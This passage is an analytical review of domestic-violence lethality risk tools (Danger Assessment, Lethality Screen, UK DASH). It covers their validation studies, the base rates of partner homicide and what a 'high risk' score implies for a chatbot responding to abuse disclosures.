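- whether the partner ever beat her while she was pregnant
- whether the partner is violently and constantly jealous

The woman in the invented message mentions only one of these, the jealousy. This version has no question about choking or about a gun her partner hasn't threatened her with, so a short form can miss the most worrying details in a message. MDCalc tells clinicians to give information and hotline numbers even to patients who don't meet the high-risk criteria.

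The DA-5 had an AUC of 0.79 in the study that produced it, but it did less well on new women. *Validation and Adaptation of the Danger Assessment-5* (2017) covers 1,081 women recruited with the help of police at the scene of domestic violence calls, 619 of whom (57%) were interviewed again after an average of seven months. The AUC for severe or nearly lethal assault was 0.68, and substituting a question about strangulation didn't change it. The paper still recommends the version with strangulation, along with immediate medical examination for high-risk women whose partners have strangled them. An examination can find injuries that need treatment now, so the question can be worth asking even if it doesn't improve the forecast.

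Five questions worked about as well here as 20 did in RAVE, although the studies involved different women. Roehl and colleagues had also found that longer assessments weren't generally more accurate. An assistant that asked openly might lose little accuracy by asking fewer questions, and a shorter set would suit someone who has only two minutes.

The Lethality Screen has 11 questions, which US police ask at the scene. Its designers wanted it to miss as few women in danger as possible. *The Lethality Screen* (2017) followed 254 women from police calls in one southwestern state for about seven months. The screen flagged 92% to 93% of those who went on to suffer severe or nearly lethal violence, but it also flagged 79% of those who did not (a specificity of 21%).

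If officers had ignored the answers and flagged 79% of women at random, they would have identified about 79% of those in danger. Using the answers raised that to 93%, a real gain but a much smaller one than the 93% sensitivity alone suggests. The size of the gain is also uncertain, because the published figures imply that only about 30 of the 254 women suffered nearly lethal violence. Two or three more misses would have lowered the sensitivity by several percentage points.

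*The Lethality Assessment Program 2.0* (Messing, Campbell and colleagues, 2024) revised the screen so that strangulation alone would put a woman in the high-danger group, as a community partner in Oklahoma had wanted, and tested it on data from 234 women. Across outcomes ranging from abuse to nearly fatal violence, sensitivity was 84% to 93% and specificity was 14% to 16%. The revised screen flagged about 85% of the women who were not harmed, so where its sensitivity was only 84%, a high result was almost no help in predicting who would be harmed. Flagging nearly everyone is not absurd, since the screen's purpose is to put women in touch with an advocate, but it comes close to giving all of them the same response.

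Police can also use the Danger Assessment for Law Enforcement, a more selective 11-item version. Garcia-Vergara and colleagues give it a sensitivity of 53% to 65% and a specificity of 72% to 77%. It raises far fewer false alarms but misses between a third and a half of the women whose partners later tried to kill them.

### Why accuracy falls from 0.92 to about 0.7

The choice of comparison women probably explains much of the drop. The telephone survey reached abused women in the general population, many of whom had suffered fairly limited violence. The women in RAVE had gone to court, called the police or fled to a shelter, and 43% had experienced severe violence at least three times in the previous six months. Their average score on the revised Danger Assessment was 15, which counts as "severe danger". The women in most danger are harder to pick out when nearly everyone in the group has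 several warning signs. Spanish researchers developed another instrument, the H-Scale, by comparing 159 killings with 2,000 other cases from official records. Garcia-Vergara and colleagues give its AUC as about 0.8, which is between the telephone survey and RAVE results.

The change of outcome matters too, because the signs that a man will kill differ somewhat from the signs that he will hit again. Campbell notes that a criminal past and drug or alcohol abuse predict another assault much better than they predict a killing. All the methods in RAVE predicted severe assaults better than assaults in general. But the outcome can't be the whole explanation, because the AUC for attempted killings was still only about 0.7 in the study of 1,008 women.

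The studies also differ in timing. In the case-control study, informants described the year that ended with the killing. Women in a prospective study describe the year before the interview, so their answers can't cover what may happen in the following months, such as the man buying a gun, losing his job or finding out that she is leaving. An assistant would have the same limitation, because it would know only what she had written so far.

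Some of the false positives in RAVE may also have been correct warnings that someone acted on in time to prevent an assault. During the follow-up, 41% of the women in the highest danger level went into hiding, compared with 7% in the lowest, and the men in the highest level were nearly three times as likely to go to jail. Yet when Roehl and colleagues allowed for time at risk, shelter, counselling, changed locks, jail and avoiding contact, the AUC for the Danger Assessment rose only from 0.67 to 0.69. They may have measured protection too crudely to remove its full effect, but protection doesn't seem to explain most of the gap.

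It is harder to say how the women lost to follow-up would have changed the results. Both RAVE and the DA-5 study lost about 40% of their participants. In RAVE, the women whom interviewers couldn't reach again had reported more severe violence at the start. Some may have gone into hiding, and others may have suffered the worst attacks or been killed. Arrest records covered all the men but captured only 18% of the assaults that women reported.

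For predicting the coming months, about 0.7 is a better guide than 0.92. People who disclose abuse to an assistant may vary more than women in a family court, which would make them somewhat easier to rank, but nobody has tested this. The prospective results depended on trained interviewers who asked every question. Roehl and colleagues point out that researchers gave the assessments in RAVE, and that results might differ when practitioners give them in ordinary use. The researchers also left out the calendar, which the 2004 study didn't test either, so there is little evidence on how much it adds.

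### India, Kenya and couples other than a man abusing a woman

A risk factor that identifies dangerous men in Baltimore may be too rare or too common to do so elsewhere. In *Assessing risk for severe domestic violence and related homicides*, Sabri, Campbell and colleagues (2024) adapted the Danger Assessment for India and followed 150 women in rural areas of Aligarh district for three months, with none dropping out. Over the three months, 58 of the women's husbands or partners choked them or attacked them with a weapon. Owning a weapon (reworded to include knives), unemployment, forced sex and control of the woman's daily activities did not predict these attacks. Withholding food and other necessities did, with a risk ratio of about 10, and so did support for the abuse from the man's parents or other relatives.

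The Indian version has 26 questions and an AUC of 0.80, compared with 0.74 for the original. But Sabri and colleagues selected the questions from more than 50 candidates, set the weights and measured the accuracy on the same 150 women, so some of the improvement would probably disappear in a new group. Without the weights, the new version's AUC was 0.68, lower than the original's. The team also made an 11-question version for danger from in-laws, with an AUC of 0.76. An assistant that considers only the partner could miss that danger.

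Wood, Perrin and colleagues (2024), in *Risk for Severe Intimate Partner Violence in Nairobi's Informal Settlements*, also shortened the Danger Assessment, using data from 103 women in Kenya. The original questions had an AUC of 0.73 over three months. A shorter set of 16 reached 0.75, and weighting them raised it to 0.78. Again, the researchers chose and tested the questions on the same women. The outcome was kicking or choking at least three times, and the strongest predictor was earlier choking, so the result partly shows that men who choke their partners go on doing it. That is useful to know but is not the same as predicting a killing. Drug use, drinking, having a child who wasn't his and having left him in the past year did not predict severe violence well enough to be kept in the shorter set.

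There is less evidence from elsewhere. *A comprehensive model for intimate partner violence in South African primary care* doubted that the danger scoring suited a country with such high unemployment. *These Questions Have Everything That Happens to me* recommended immediate use of a Brazilian version after studying whether women understood the questions and found them relevant, but did no new test of whether the answers predicted anything.

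Almost all of these figures concern women abused by men. Campbell wrote in 2005 that nobody had validated an instrument on cases of women killing their male partners. Most such killings follow the man's violence against the woman, so the usual questions may detect some of the danger to him, but only by asking what he has done to her. An assistant can't use those questions to score the danger to a man who says his girlfriend has threatened him with a knife.

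*Danger Assessment-Revised* (Glass and Campbell, 2007) is a separate form for women abused by women. Like the original, it has a calendar and a list of risk factors, but its introduction warns of "the danger of repeat abuse" instead of homicide, because the research behind it was about repeated assault. A high score is a reason to expect more violence, but it doesn't measure the chance that a woman's partner will kill her. An assistant that treated the two forms as interchangeable would give her a warning that the research doesn't support.

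## Missed cases when police and services grade risk

British police officers assess danger in much worse conditions than the researchers who tested the Danger Assessment. Since 2009 most UK forces have used the DASH checklist (Domestic Abuse, Stalking and Harassment and Honour-Based Violence), which an officer goes through with the victim at the scene or soon afterwards. The officer uses the answers to grade the risk, which largely determines how much help the victim gets.

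### How 27 answers become a grade

The questions include injuries, fear, separation, stalking, weapons, choking, money, and the partner's drinking and criminal history. The officer records a yes, a no, or some version of "don't know" or "refused", then grades the case as standard, medium or high risk. *Dashing Hopes?* (Turner, Medina and Brown, 2019) gives the official meanings. "High" means the officer believes serious harm could happen at any time, "medium" means serious harm is unlikely unless circumstances change, and "standard" means no evidence points to serious harm.

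Guidance suggests grading a case high if it has 14 or more yes answers, but the officer makes the final decision. An officer can also grade a case high because the abuse is escalating, the partner has made serious threats, or the victim seems to be playing things down (Caulfield, Gray and colleagues, 2025, *The Domestic Abuse, Stalking and Harassment and Honour-Based Violence (DASH) Risk Assessment*).

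The woman with the jealous boyfriend would give two clear yeses, for choking and for jealousy or control. The 27 questions cover whether he has used a weapon or object to hurt her, but not whether he owns a gun. Her count would be far below 14, so a high grade would depend on the officer noticing the gun and the moving date. "Medium" would be an odd grade for her, since her circumstances will change on the 14th.

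A high grade sends a case to a Multi-Agency Risk Assessment Conference (MARAC), where police, health, housing, probation and specialist advocates share information on the most dangerous cases (SafeLives, *Marac data*). Victims usually need a high grade to get this kind of support, according to Demony and Tabahriti (2025) in *UK minister says domestic abuse risk assessment tool 'doesn't work'*. Some police forces also pass a case to their own specialists only above a certain grade.

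Bethany Fields went to a police station in northern England to report her ex-boyfriend, who had threatened to kill her. The officer did not grade her as high risk, and a month later he stabbed her to death. Reuters' *Exclusive-Britain reassesses 'flawed' domestic abuse risk tool* (2025) reports that the police watchdog found the officer was too inexperienced for the job and had no proper supervision. The watchdog also criticised the risk form because its "don't know" box makes it easier for an officer not to follow up on a possible yes.

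### How often police gave a lower grade before serious harm

Several research teams have looked back at the risk grades officers gave before a later attack. Caulfield and colleagues studied the Dyfed-Powys force in Wales and also summarise Chalkley and Strang's earlier study in Dorset. A September 2025 policy brief from the Centre for Economic Performance (CEP) at the London School of Economics gives figures that the BBC traces to Greater Manchester Police. Turner and colleagues used records from a large city force they had agreed not to name.

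| Police force | What happened later | Share with a high grade beforehand | Share of comparison cases with a high grade | AUC |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Dorset | Killing or near-killing | 22 of 67 (33%) | Not reported | – |
| Dyfed-Powys | Killing or other potentially deadly offence | 16 of 62 (26%) | 23 of 432 (5%) | 0.67 |
| Greater Manchester | Repeat attack | 215 of 1,917 (11%) | Not reported | – |
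| Unnamed city force | Serious harm within a year | 5.7% | 3.7% (all partner cases) | 0.54 |

In every row, at least two thirds of the cases that ended badly had a standard or medium grade. But the rows count different outcomes. CEP counted any repeat attack, whereas a high grade is a forecast of serious harm, so an officer who graded a case medium before a later slap wasn't clearly wrong. Some of the 1,702 "missed" attacks in Manchester were probably minor in this way. In the unnamed city, "serious harm" started at assault with injury, which is much less severe than killing.

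Officers in that city still missed most of the victims who later came to serious harm. They gave a high grade to 3.7% of partner cases, but 5.6% of the victims were seriously harmed within a year, so they would have missed a third of those victims even if every high grade had been correct. Caulfield and colleagues found that only 5.7% of the people later harmed had a high grade, hardly more than the 3.7% expected if officers had chosen at random. Turner and colleagues called the officers' predictions "little better than random".

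Newspapers have widely quoted a figure from a later study by the same researchers, that police using DASH misjudged 96.3% of high-risk victims. "High-risk" here means that the person later suffered an assault with injury or something worse. The researchers analysed about 84,000 incidents. Reuters gives the number as 350,000, which was the size of the original database before the researchers removed incomplete records and kept only one incident per couple or pair of relatives.

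The Dyfed-Powys study comes closest to addressing the question of who will kill. Caulfield and colleagues started with 141 people who had committed murder, manslaughter, attempted murder, arson endangering life or assault with intent to cause serious harm. Only 62 had an earlier DASH that the researchers could use. Officers had graded 16 of those cases as high risk, about five times the rate among controls, and the other 46 lower. The remaining 79 offenders had no usable grade, so a high grade preceded only about one in nine of these offences.

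When a force gives few high grades, most killings will follow lower grades even if the grades are informative. Caulfield and colleagues call this the "low risk paradox" and argue that people shouldn't judge an instrument by its misses alone. This is a fair point about the instrument, because a force could miss hardly anyone by grading nearly everyone high. CEP cites an inspectorate's finding that the share of high grades ranged from under 10% in some forces to over 80% in others.

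If an assistant gave its most important safety advice only to people it judged to be in high danger, and judged danger as accurately as the Dyfed-Powys officers did, about three quarters of those facing a potentially deadly attack would not get that advice.

### The checklist or the people using it

Ellen Miller, the head of SafeLives, the charity that co-developed DASH, told Reuters that the problem was police officers' "values and behaviours", not the form. Some evidence supports this. In fieldwork that Caulfield and colleagues cite, some officers pasted in answers from an earlier assessment, or filled in the form only when they thought a prosecution was likely. In the city that Turner and colleagues studied, all 27 answers were "not known" in 19% of incidents, and at least one answer was "not known" in another 11%.

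Dyfed-Powys had tried to fix these problems. The force trained its frontline staff in coercive control, aimed to complete a DASH at every incident, and set up a desk that told officers at the scene about the suspect's history. Supervisors then checked each grade before the end of the shift. Caulfield and colleagues suggest that these measures explain why they found an AUC of 0.67 when earlier studies found about 0.55, though they call this explanation speculative.

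The choice of comparison cases may explain as much. The Dyfed-Powys controls had committed one recorded domestic offence and no more during the study period, which made them unusually easy to tell apart from people who went on to commit a potentially deadly attack. Turner and colleagues instead compared people who came to serious harm with everybody else. The Dyfed-Powys study also left out forms with more than three unanswered questions, which may have removed some of the most chaotic and dangerous cases. The force partly funded the research and employed two of its four authors. Still, an AUC of 0.67 is about what the Danger Assessment achieves in studies that follow women forward in time, so a carefully used DASH may be no worse than the alternatives.

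The officers' professional judgement seems to have added little. When Caulfield and colleagues ignored the officers' grades and just counted the yes answers, the predictions were almost exactly as good. Specialists' judgement may add more. Djanomi Robinson of Sistah Space, a charity for African and Caribbean heritage women, told the BBC that some of its clients score low on DASH even though its specialists can tell that their situation is serious.

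Fifteen of the 27 questions did not distinguish the potentially deadly offenders from the controls. Caulfield and colleagues made a short form from the five that worked best together: whether the suspect has a criminal history, has had recent problems with drink, drugs or mental health, has breached bail or a court order, has used a weapon or object to hurt the victim, and whether the victim has left or tried to leave in the past year. The short form had an AUC of 0.80, but the researchers chose and tested the questions on the same offenders, and they warn that the figure may fall in a new group. Choking was more common among the potentially deadly offenders (30%) than among the controls (12%), but it was not one of the five.

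### Why police records predicted better

Turner, Brown and Medina-Ariza returned to the city's data in *Predicting Domestic Abuse (Fairly) and Police Risk Assessment* (2022). They gave a statistical model 97 pieces of information about each case, including the DASH answers, both people's criminal histories, earlier domestic incidents and facts about the neighbourhood. For partner violence, the model's AUC was 0.748, compared with about 0.55 for DASH. The history of offending and abuse was the most useful information, especially the time since the last incident, while the DASH answers added almost nothing.

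One reason is that a record doesn't depend on what a frightened person is willing to tell a police officer, perhaps with the suspect in the next room. It also covers things the victim may not know, such as what the suspect did to someone else years ago. And it gives dates and counts, while DASH gives yes-or-no answers. Turner and colleagues included a variable for cases in which the victim's answer about the suspect's criminal history contradicted the police files.

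Part of the model's advantage over officers may be overstated, because the outcomes in these studies also come from police records, and some people are much more likely than others to have their violence recorded. A model can therefore learn whose violence the police tend to hear about as well as who is dangerous. Accuracy also differed between ethnic and socioeconomic groups, although Turner and colleagues report that the model predicted better than officers for every group.

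CEP's researchers had similar results in Manchester. Models using criminal histories cut the error rate to as low as 6.1% and identified up to 1,234 of the 1,702 repeat attacks that DASH grades had missed. The brief omits the number of false alarms, which was probably large. If 6.1% is the share of unflagged cases that led to another attack, the 468 attacks still missed imply that the model flagged more than half of the 16,203 cases. CEP's recommendation to screen cases first with criminal records, then use a second instrument to remove false positives, fits this reading.

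Records may also be worse at predicting killings than at predicting assaults. Chalkley and Strang, and an earlier study in the Thames Valley, found that men in their comparison groups had more arrests and convictions than the men who killed or nearly killed. In Dyfed-Powys, by contrast, a simple score based on the number of past offences and past violent offences had an AUC of 0.82. But the researchers had removed anyone who had been in prison during the study period from the controls, which would make a criminal past look more distinctive than it is.

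A conversational assistant has no access to any of these files. It has only one person's account, written for another purpose, and can't check it. By asking openly, it could recover a little of the missing information, because the victim's own answer about the suspect's criminal history was the strongest single predictor in Dyfed-Powys. In England and Wales, it could also mention the Domestic Violence Disclosure Scheme (Clare's Law) without forming any view of how dangerous the partner is. The College of Policing's *Risks and vulnerabilities* explains that the scheme lets people ask the police whether a partner has a history of domestic abuse.

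### The defence that DASH was never meant to predict

Defenders of DASH say these studies test how well it predicts violence, which it wasn't designed to do. In SafeLives' *Risk pathways and our position on DASH* (2025), Miller describes it as a tool to guide a conversation with the victim, who is the best judge of her own danger. On this view, the questions structure a professional's judgement. They help an officer to ask about choking when the victim has only mentioned shouting, and the notes help in planning her safety even if the total score predicts nothing. Heather Strang, a Cambridge criminologist and critic of DASH who co-wrote the Dorset study, agrees that it wasn't designed to predict.

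This argument supports asking the questions, but it only weakly supports assigning a grade. "Serious harm could happen at any time" is a forecast, whatever the form's designers intended. In SafeLives' *DASH resources*, the checklist's aims include identifying high-risk cases and deciding which ones go to a MARAC. When a service uses the grade to decide which women get help, the grade's accuracy matters a great deal.

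A silent estimate is harder to defend in this way because it doesn't guide a conversation about danger. If it is wrong, the woman gets no other benefit from it.

Police could miss fewer people by lowering the threshold for a high grade. In the unnamed city, officers graded 20.1% of partner cases medium. Treating those as high would have sent more than six times as many people to MARACs. Caulfield and colleagues object that this would spread limited resources more thinly and might lead to more violence if the most dangerous offenders got less attention. Lowering the threshold also wouldn't make the grades better at distinguishing more dangerous cases from less dangerous ones.

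An assistant doesn't have to ration safety information, so it could lower its threshold until everyone who discloses abuse receives it, but then it would no longer need to estimate how dangerous the partner is.

### What the UK has changed

In August 2025 Jess Phillips, the safeguarding minister, said her instinct was that DASH "doesn't work", but that services had to make the best of it until she could replace it. The government had already commissioned SafeLives to do what the BBC called an initial review of how agencies handle risk. SafeLives says the work is a short exercise to gather the views of survivors and professionals for the Home Office, and "not a review or rewrite of DASH". It wants the government to lead a full review and update the checklist, but to keep it until there is a tested alternative.

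Critics thought SafeLives was the wrong choice. Tsantekidou (2025), in *Did Labour let down abused women?*, objected that the charity had received public money to train people to use DASH, the tool whose failures were at issue. Responding to a similar criticism, Miller said DASH was not a major source of the charity's income.

The police had begun to replace DASH before this. The College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, reviewed the checklist in 2015 and then developed the Domestic Abuse Risk Assessment (DARA) for officers at the scene. NPCC's *Police use of domestic abuse risk assessment tools* (2025), a statement from the police chiefs' council, explains that DARA uses more open questions and focuses more on coercive control, which will give officers a fuller account of the abuse. A fuller account would not necessarily make their grades better at predicting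 killings.

Police chiefs decided in 2022 that forces should use DARA, but in 2025 the BBC found that 20 of the 39 forces that answered its requests were still using DASH. In its guidance, the College now expects police to use DARA for the first assessment and allows DASH for the more detailed one that may follow. SafeLives points out that DARA is for police only and doesn't cover honour-based abuse, and most other agencies still use DASH.

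The Home Office's *Freedom from violence and abuse volume 2* (December 2025) promised to review and improve police risk assessment, publish guidance in spring 2026 on how agencies should assess risk together, and improve frontline training by 2029. It also promised to put domestic abuse specialists in every force in England and Wales to check officers' risk assessments, under a policy named after Raneem, Nour Norris's niece. These commitments do not set a date for ending the use of DASH or choose a replacement for services outside the police.

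British officials have also looked at Spain, where police have used a national system called VioGén since 2007. Turner and colleagues call it "dynamic" because police reassess a case as it develops, which addresses Phillips's complaint that risk can be different 20 minutes later. Reuters reports that Spain's interior ministry updated the system in January 2025 to make it more effective. Neither fact shows that VioGén misses fewer women than DASH. Showing that would require the grades Spanish police gave both to women whose partners later killed them and to women who survived.

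Under the College's guidance, officers should treat every domestic abuse case as high risk until they have assessed it, and they should tell a victim if they conclude that she is at high risk. An assistant that followed these rules would not treat a short or calm message as evidence of safety, and it would have to tell a user whom it judged to be at high risk.

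## What a high score means when killings are rare

If an assistant tells a user that she is at high risk, she may reasonably want to know how likely her partner is to kill her. Sensitivity and specificity aren't enough to work this out. Sensitivity is the share of women killed by their partners who had high scores, and specificity is the share of the other abused women who didn't have high scores. Calculating her risk also requires the base rate, which here is the share of abused women whose partners kill them in a year.

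### How often abusive partners kill

Official statistics count killings and abused people separately, so the rate has to be calculated. *Homicide Victimization in the United States, 2023* (Remrey, 2025) estimates that 4,360 women and girls died by homicide in 2023 and that an intimate partner killed 35.8% of them, or about 1,560. *The National Intimate Partner and Sexual Violence Survey* (Zhang Kudon, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 6.7 million US women had experienced sexual violence, physical violence or stalking by a partner in the previous 12 months, including 1.9 million who had experienced physical violence. Dividing the killings by these totals gives 23 per 100,000 women who had experienced any of these forms of abuse and 82 per 100,000 who had experienced physical violence.

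Both rates are somewhat too high because some of the killers had not previously abused the women they killed. Campbell and colleagues cite earlier studies in which 67% to 80% of such murders followed physical abuse. Counting only those murders lowers the 23 to between 16 and 19, and the 82 to between 55 and 66. The survey is also a source of uncertainty because only 16.5% of the people sampled responded.

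A count from Oklahoma supports the upper end of this range. *Police Departments' Use of the Lethality Assessment Program* (Messing, Campbell and colleagues, 2014) reports 1,079 women injured by a partner for every woman aged 18 to 44 who died, or about 93 deaths per 100,000 injured women. A narrower definition of abuse gives a higher rate. *Key Findings from the 2024 NCVS*, a Bureau of Justice Statistics report on a national crime survey, puts partner violence at 782,900 incidents against men and women. Remrey's figures imply about 2,475 partner homicides of men and women in 2023, or roughly 316 per 100,000 incidents. The rate per person would be higher, because one person can report several incidents.

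The rate in England and Wales is far lower. Male partners and ex-partners killed 178 women there in the three years to March 2024, or about 59 a year (Office for National Statistics, 2025). In the year to March 2025, 2.2 million women experienced domestic abuse, which gives 2.7 killings per 100,000 abused women. The 2.2 million includes women abused by relatives. If we count only abuse and killings by partners and ex-partners, but include male victims, the rate is about 2 per 100,000 victims. The Office for National Statistics recorded 67 such killings that year, and its survey found partner abuse among 6.1% of people aged 16 and over.

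American women do face more danger from their partners. Rowh and Jack (2024), in *Notes from the Field*, found that partners killed 0.96 in every 100,000 US women a year, about four times the rate in England and Wales. Much of the remaining gap comes from what each survey counts as abuse. The British survey includes emotional and economic abuse, so it finds many more abused people for each killing. In its *Domestic abuse in England and Wales overview* (2026), the Office for National Statistics raised its estimate of abused women to 2.8 million, and it thinks the increase came partly from a change in the questionnaire. With the same number of killings, the higher estimate would cut the rate of killings among abused women from 2.7 to 2.1.

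The annual base rate could be from about 2 to a few hundred per 100,000, depending on the country and who counts as abused. The examples below assume 50 per 100,000, or 1 in 2,000, which is within the US range.

### People who write to an assistant

No study has measured the rate among people who describe a partner to a chatbot. It could be higher than among abused women in general, because people often look for help when something has changed. Campbell's *Intimate Partner Violence Risk Assessment* summarises in-depth interviews with 30 women who had survived an attempted killing. In 73% of the cases, there had been a significant change in the relationship, usually the woman leaving. Messing, Campbell and colleagues cite research showing that women call the police more often as the violence becomes more severe or frequent, and the same may be true of writing to an assistant.

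But writing to an assistant is much easier than calling the police. Many users will ask about a partner who sulks or reads their messages but has never hit them, which would lower the rate of killings. Some of the women in most danger may write nothing because their partner checks their phone.

One average would also hide large differences between users. Rowh and Jack found that Black women were about 13.4% of the US population they studied but 29.9% of the women killed by partners. A woman about to leave a violent man is probably in more danger this month than an annual average suggests. A designer could start from a higher base rate for women who are leaving, but the weighted Danger Assessment already adds points for separation, so the designer would have to avoid counting it twice.

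### The Danger Assessment applied to 100,000 women

Suppose that 100,000 abused women answer the original 15 questions, and that partners kill 50 of them in the following year. Applying the 2004 cutoffs gives these results:

| Score treated as high | Women killed who scored high | Women killed who scored low | Women not killed who scored high | Chance of being killed after a high score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
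| 4 or more | 42 | 8 | 39,200 | 1 in 941 |
| 7 or more | 29 | 21 | 12,900 | 1 in 446 |
| 9 or more | 20 | 30 | 6,300 | 1 in 317 |

With a cutoff of 7, the questionnaire identifies 58% of the 50 women, or 29. It also gives a high score to 12.9% of the other 99,950, or about 12,900. A woman with a high score therefore has a 1 in 446 chance that her partner will kill her within the year, a positive predictive value of about 0.22%.

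The score is still informative. A woman who scores below 7 has about a 1 in 4,150 chance of being killed by her partner, and a woman who scores 7 or higher is about nine times as likely to be killed. The high scorers' risk is more than 200 times that of the average American woman. But 21 of the 50 women whose partners kill them score below 7.

Changing the base rate makes little difference to the number of false positives, because nearly all the women survive in every case. It makes a great deal of difference to what a high score means. With the cutoff still at 7:

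| Killings per 100,000 abused women in a year | Identified by a high score | Chance of being killed after a high score |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 2.7 (England and Wales, all domestic abuse) | 1.6 | 1 in 8,200 |
| 23 (US, sexual violence, physical violence or stalking) | 13 | 1 in 968 |
| 50 (the example) | 29 | 1 in 446 |
| 82 (US, physical violence) | 48 | 1 in 272 |
| 500 (a hypothetical group in much more danger) | 290 | 1 in 45 |

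The last row is probably too favourable to the questionnaire, because it uses the same specificity for a much more dangerous group. Specificity was much lower in RAVE, the follow-up study of women, most of whom had gone to court, the police or a shelter. A designer who raises the base rate to reflect a group like that should also expect more of the women in it to score high.

### Bayes' rule and the likelihood ratio

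Bayes' rule gives the same results without a table. It is simplest in terms of odds, which compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it doesn't:

odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

For a high score, the likelihood ratio is the share of murdered women who scored high divided by the share of other women who did, or sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity). With a cutoff of 7, that is 0.58 ÷ 0.129, or about 4.5. The odds before the test are 50 to 99,950, or 1 to 1,999. Multiplying them by this ratio gives odds of about 1 to 445, or a probability of about 1 in 446.

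A low score roughly halves the odds, because its ratio is (1 − sensitivity) ÷ specificity, here 0.42 ÷ 0.871, or about 0.48.

A likelihood ratio of 1 would mean the result carried no information. For high scores on the original questionnaire, the ratio is 2.1 with a cutoff of 4 and 6.3 with a cutoff of 9, and it doesn't improve with a cutoff of 10. The highest level of the weighted version, "extreme danger", is much more informative. Campbell's slides list its specificity as 98% and its sensitivity as 35% in one place and 57% in another. The likelihood ratio is therefore between 17.5 and 28.5, and the chance of a killing is between 1 in 115 and 1 in 71. But a specificity of 98% means that only about seven of the 328 comparison women scored this high, so a few more or fewer would change the ratio considerably.

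Individual danger signs have likelihood ratios too. In the 2004 study, the ratio was about 4.9 for choking (56% ÷ 11.5%) and about 3.4 for a gun in the house (53% ÷ 15.4%). The woman in the invented message about the jealous boyfriend mentioned both. Multiplying the two ratios would raise her estimated risk of being killed from 1 in 2,000 to about 1 in 120.

That is probably too high, because the signs tend to occur together. Counting her plan to move out would inflate the estimate further. Multiplying by nine, the homicide study's highest figure for women who had left a highly controlling man, would give about 1 in 14. Using the choking alone gives 1 in 411. A language model could produce any of these figures from the same message, depending on how it combined the evidence.

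### Results that barely change the odds

A high-danger result on the police Lethality Screen has a likelihood ratio of only 0.92 ÷ 0.79, or about 1.2. If the screen predicted killings as well as it predicts severe violence, a high-danger result would raise a woman's estimated risk of being killed from 1 in 2,000 to about 1 in 1,700. Officers would then treat her as a high-danger case despite this small increase.

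*The Lethality Screen* (2017) also reports a negative predictive value of 93% to 96%, which is the share of women with a low result who did not suffer the violence in question. The value is high largely because most of the women in the study did not suffer that violence. The published figures imply that roughly 10% to 17% did, so predicting that no one would suffer it would have been right 83% to 90% of the time. The screen improved on that by several percentage points.

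Because killings are rare, even a useless test has an excellent negative predictive value. If a coin toss decided which of the 100,000 women were rated low-risk, about 99.95% of the women in that group would survive the year. Among women rated low-risk by the Danger Assessment, with a cutoff of 7, the figure would be 99.98%. An assistant could truthfully advertise that more than 99.9% of the people it rated low-risk were not killed, even if it had rated them at random.

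The positive predictive value of the revised Oklahoma version of the screen depends heavily on the outcome being predicted. Messing and colleagues report values ranging from 12% for near-fatal violence to 63% for abuse. The difference is mostly because abuse is more common, since the likelihood ratio stayed close to 1 across outcomes. Quoting the 63% as the chance of a near-fatal attack would overstate that chance about fivefold.

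### Why a good ranking can give bad probabilities

Calibration is a particular problem for scores from a case-control study, because the researchers choose how many killings to include. Campbell and colleagues compared 220 murdered women with 356 other abused women, so killings made up 38% of their sample. At a cutoff of 7, about 128 of the murdered women and 46 of the others scored high. Nearly three quarters of the high scorers had been murdered, but a reader who took that share as the chance of a killing after a high score would overstate the chance by a factor of more than 300.

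The usual way to turn such data into a prediction is logistic regression. In its simplest form, this fits an equation:

log-odds of a killing = a + b × score

The slope, b, is how quickly the danger rises with the score, and the intercept, a, sets the overall level. Including far more murdered women than a random sample would contain inflates the intercept but should not change the slope, provided each group is representative of the women it stands for. The model can then rank women correctly and still give all of them a probability that is far too high.

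An outside base rate can correct this. The odds of a killing were 220 to 356 (about 0.62) in the study, but 50 to 99,950 (about 0.0005) in the example. The study's odds are about 1,235 times as high, so dividing each of its odds estimates by 1,235 corrects for the difference. In the regression, this means subtracting the natural logarithm of 1,235, about 7.1, from the intercept. The odds for a high scorer in the study were about 2.8 to 1, and dividing them by 1,235 gives 1 in 446 again.

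The correction is only as accurate as the base rate. Using 23 killings per 100,000 instead of 50 would more than halve every probability but leave the ranking unchanged. The correction also can't fix the slope, which will be too steep if the telephone survey missed the women in the most dangerous relationships.

A language model that learned about danger from this research could make the same mistake without running a regression. Campbell and colleagues write that women whose partner had used or threatened them with a weapon were 20 times more likely to be killed than other abused women. In the example, this means a risk of roughly 1 in 190 for women whose partner had done this and 1 in 4,200 for the other abused women. A model that had learned the "20 times" figure but not the base rate might well treat a killing as likely.

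### What an assistant can mean by "high risk"

"High risk" could mean that a woman is in much more danger than most abused women, or that her partner will probably kill her. A high Danger Assessment score supports only the first claim. With a cutoff of 7, an assistant that told all of the roughly 12,900 high scorers that their partners would probably kill them would be wrong about all but 29.

If an assistant told low scorers that they were at low risk, it would also be telling this to the 21 women the score missed, whose partners were about to kill them. The statement might be accurate as a probability, since a 1 in 4,150 chance is small, but a woman could easily hear it as permission to stop worrying.

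In the Lethality Assessment Program, US police officers tell a woman with a high-danger result that she is in danger and that people in her situation have been killed. The second statement is true and doesn't give her a false probability, although it would also be true for many women with a low result. An assistant could use similar wording.

Keeping the estimate silent avoids the problem of how to word it, but the estimate still has to be calibrated. Suppose a designer wants the assistant to change its reply when the chance of a killing passes 1%. With a calibrated version of the 15-question score, almost nobody would pass that threshold, because even a score of 9 or more means a chance of only about 1 in 317. With the uncorrected probabilities from the case-control study, a large share of abused women would pass it. Whether 1% is a sensible threshold depends on how much harm false alarms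 and missed cases would do.

### Severe assault is much more common

Someone could fairly object that killing is the wrong outcome to predict. A woman also wants to know whether her partner will choke her unconscious or break her jaw. Because such attacks are far more common than killings, a questionnaire can be useful for predicting them even if it is worse at separating the women who will be attacked from those who won't.

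In RAVE, 84 of the 388 women followed up after taking the Danger Assessment suffered a severe assault within six to twelve months or so. That is a base rate of about 22%, more than 400 times the rate of killings in the example. Treating the two upper danger levels as high gives:

| | Severely assaulted | Not severely assaulted | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| High | 66 | 157 | 223 |
| Low | 18 | 147 | 165 |
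| Total | 84 | 304 | 388 |

The likelihood ratio for a high score is only about 1.5, a third of the 4.5 in the killing example. But 66 of the 223 women with high scores were severely assaulted, so the PPV is 30%, compared with 0.22% in the killing example. About one in nine women with low scores were severely assaulted. These rates need no correction for sampling, because the researchers followed the women forward and counted the assaults.

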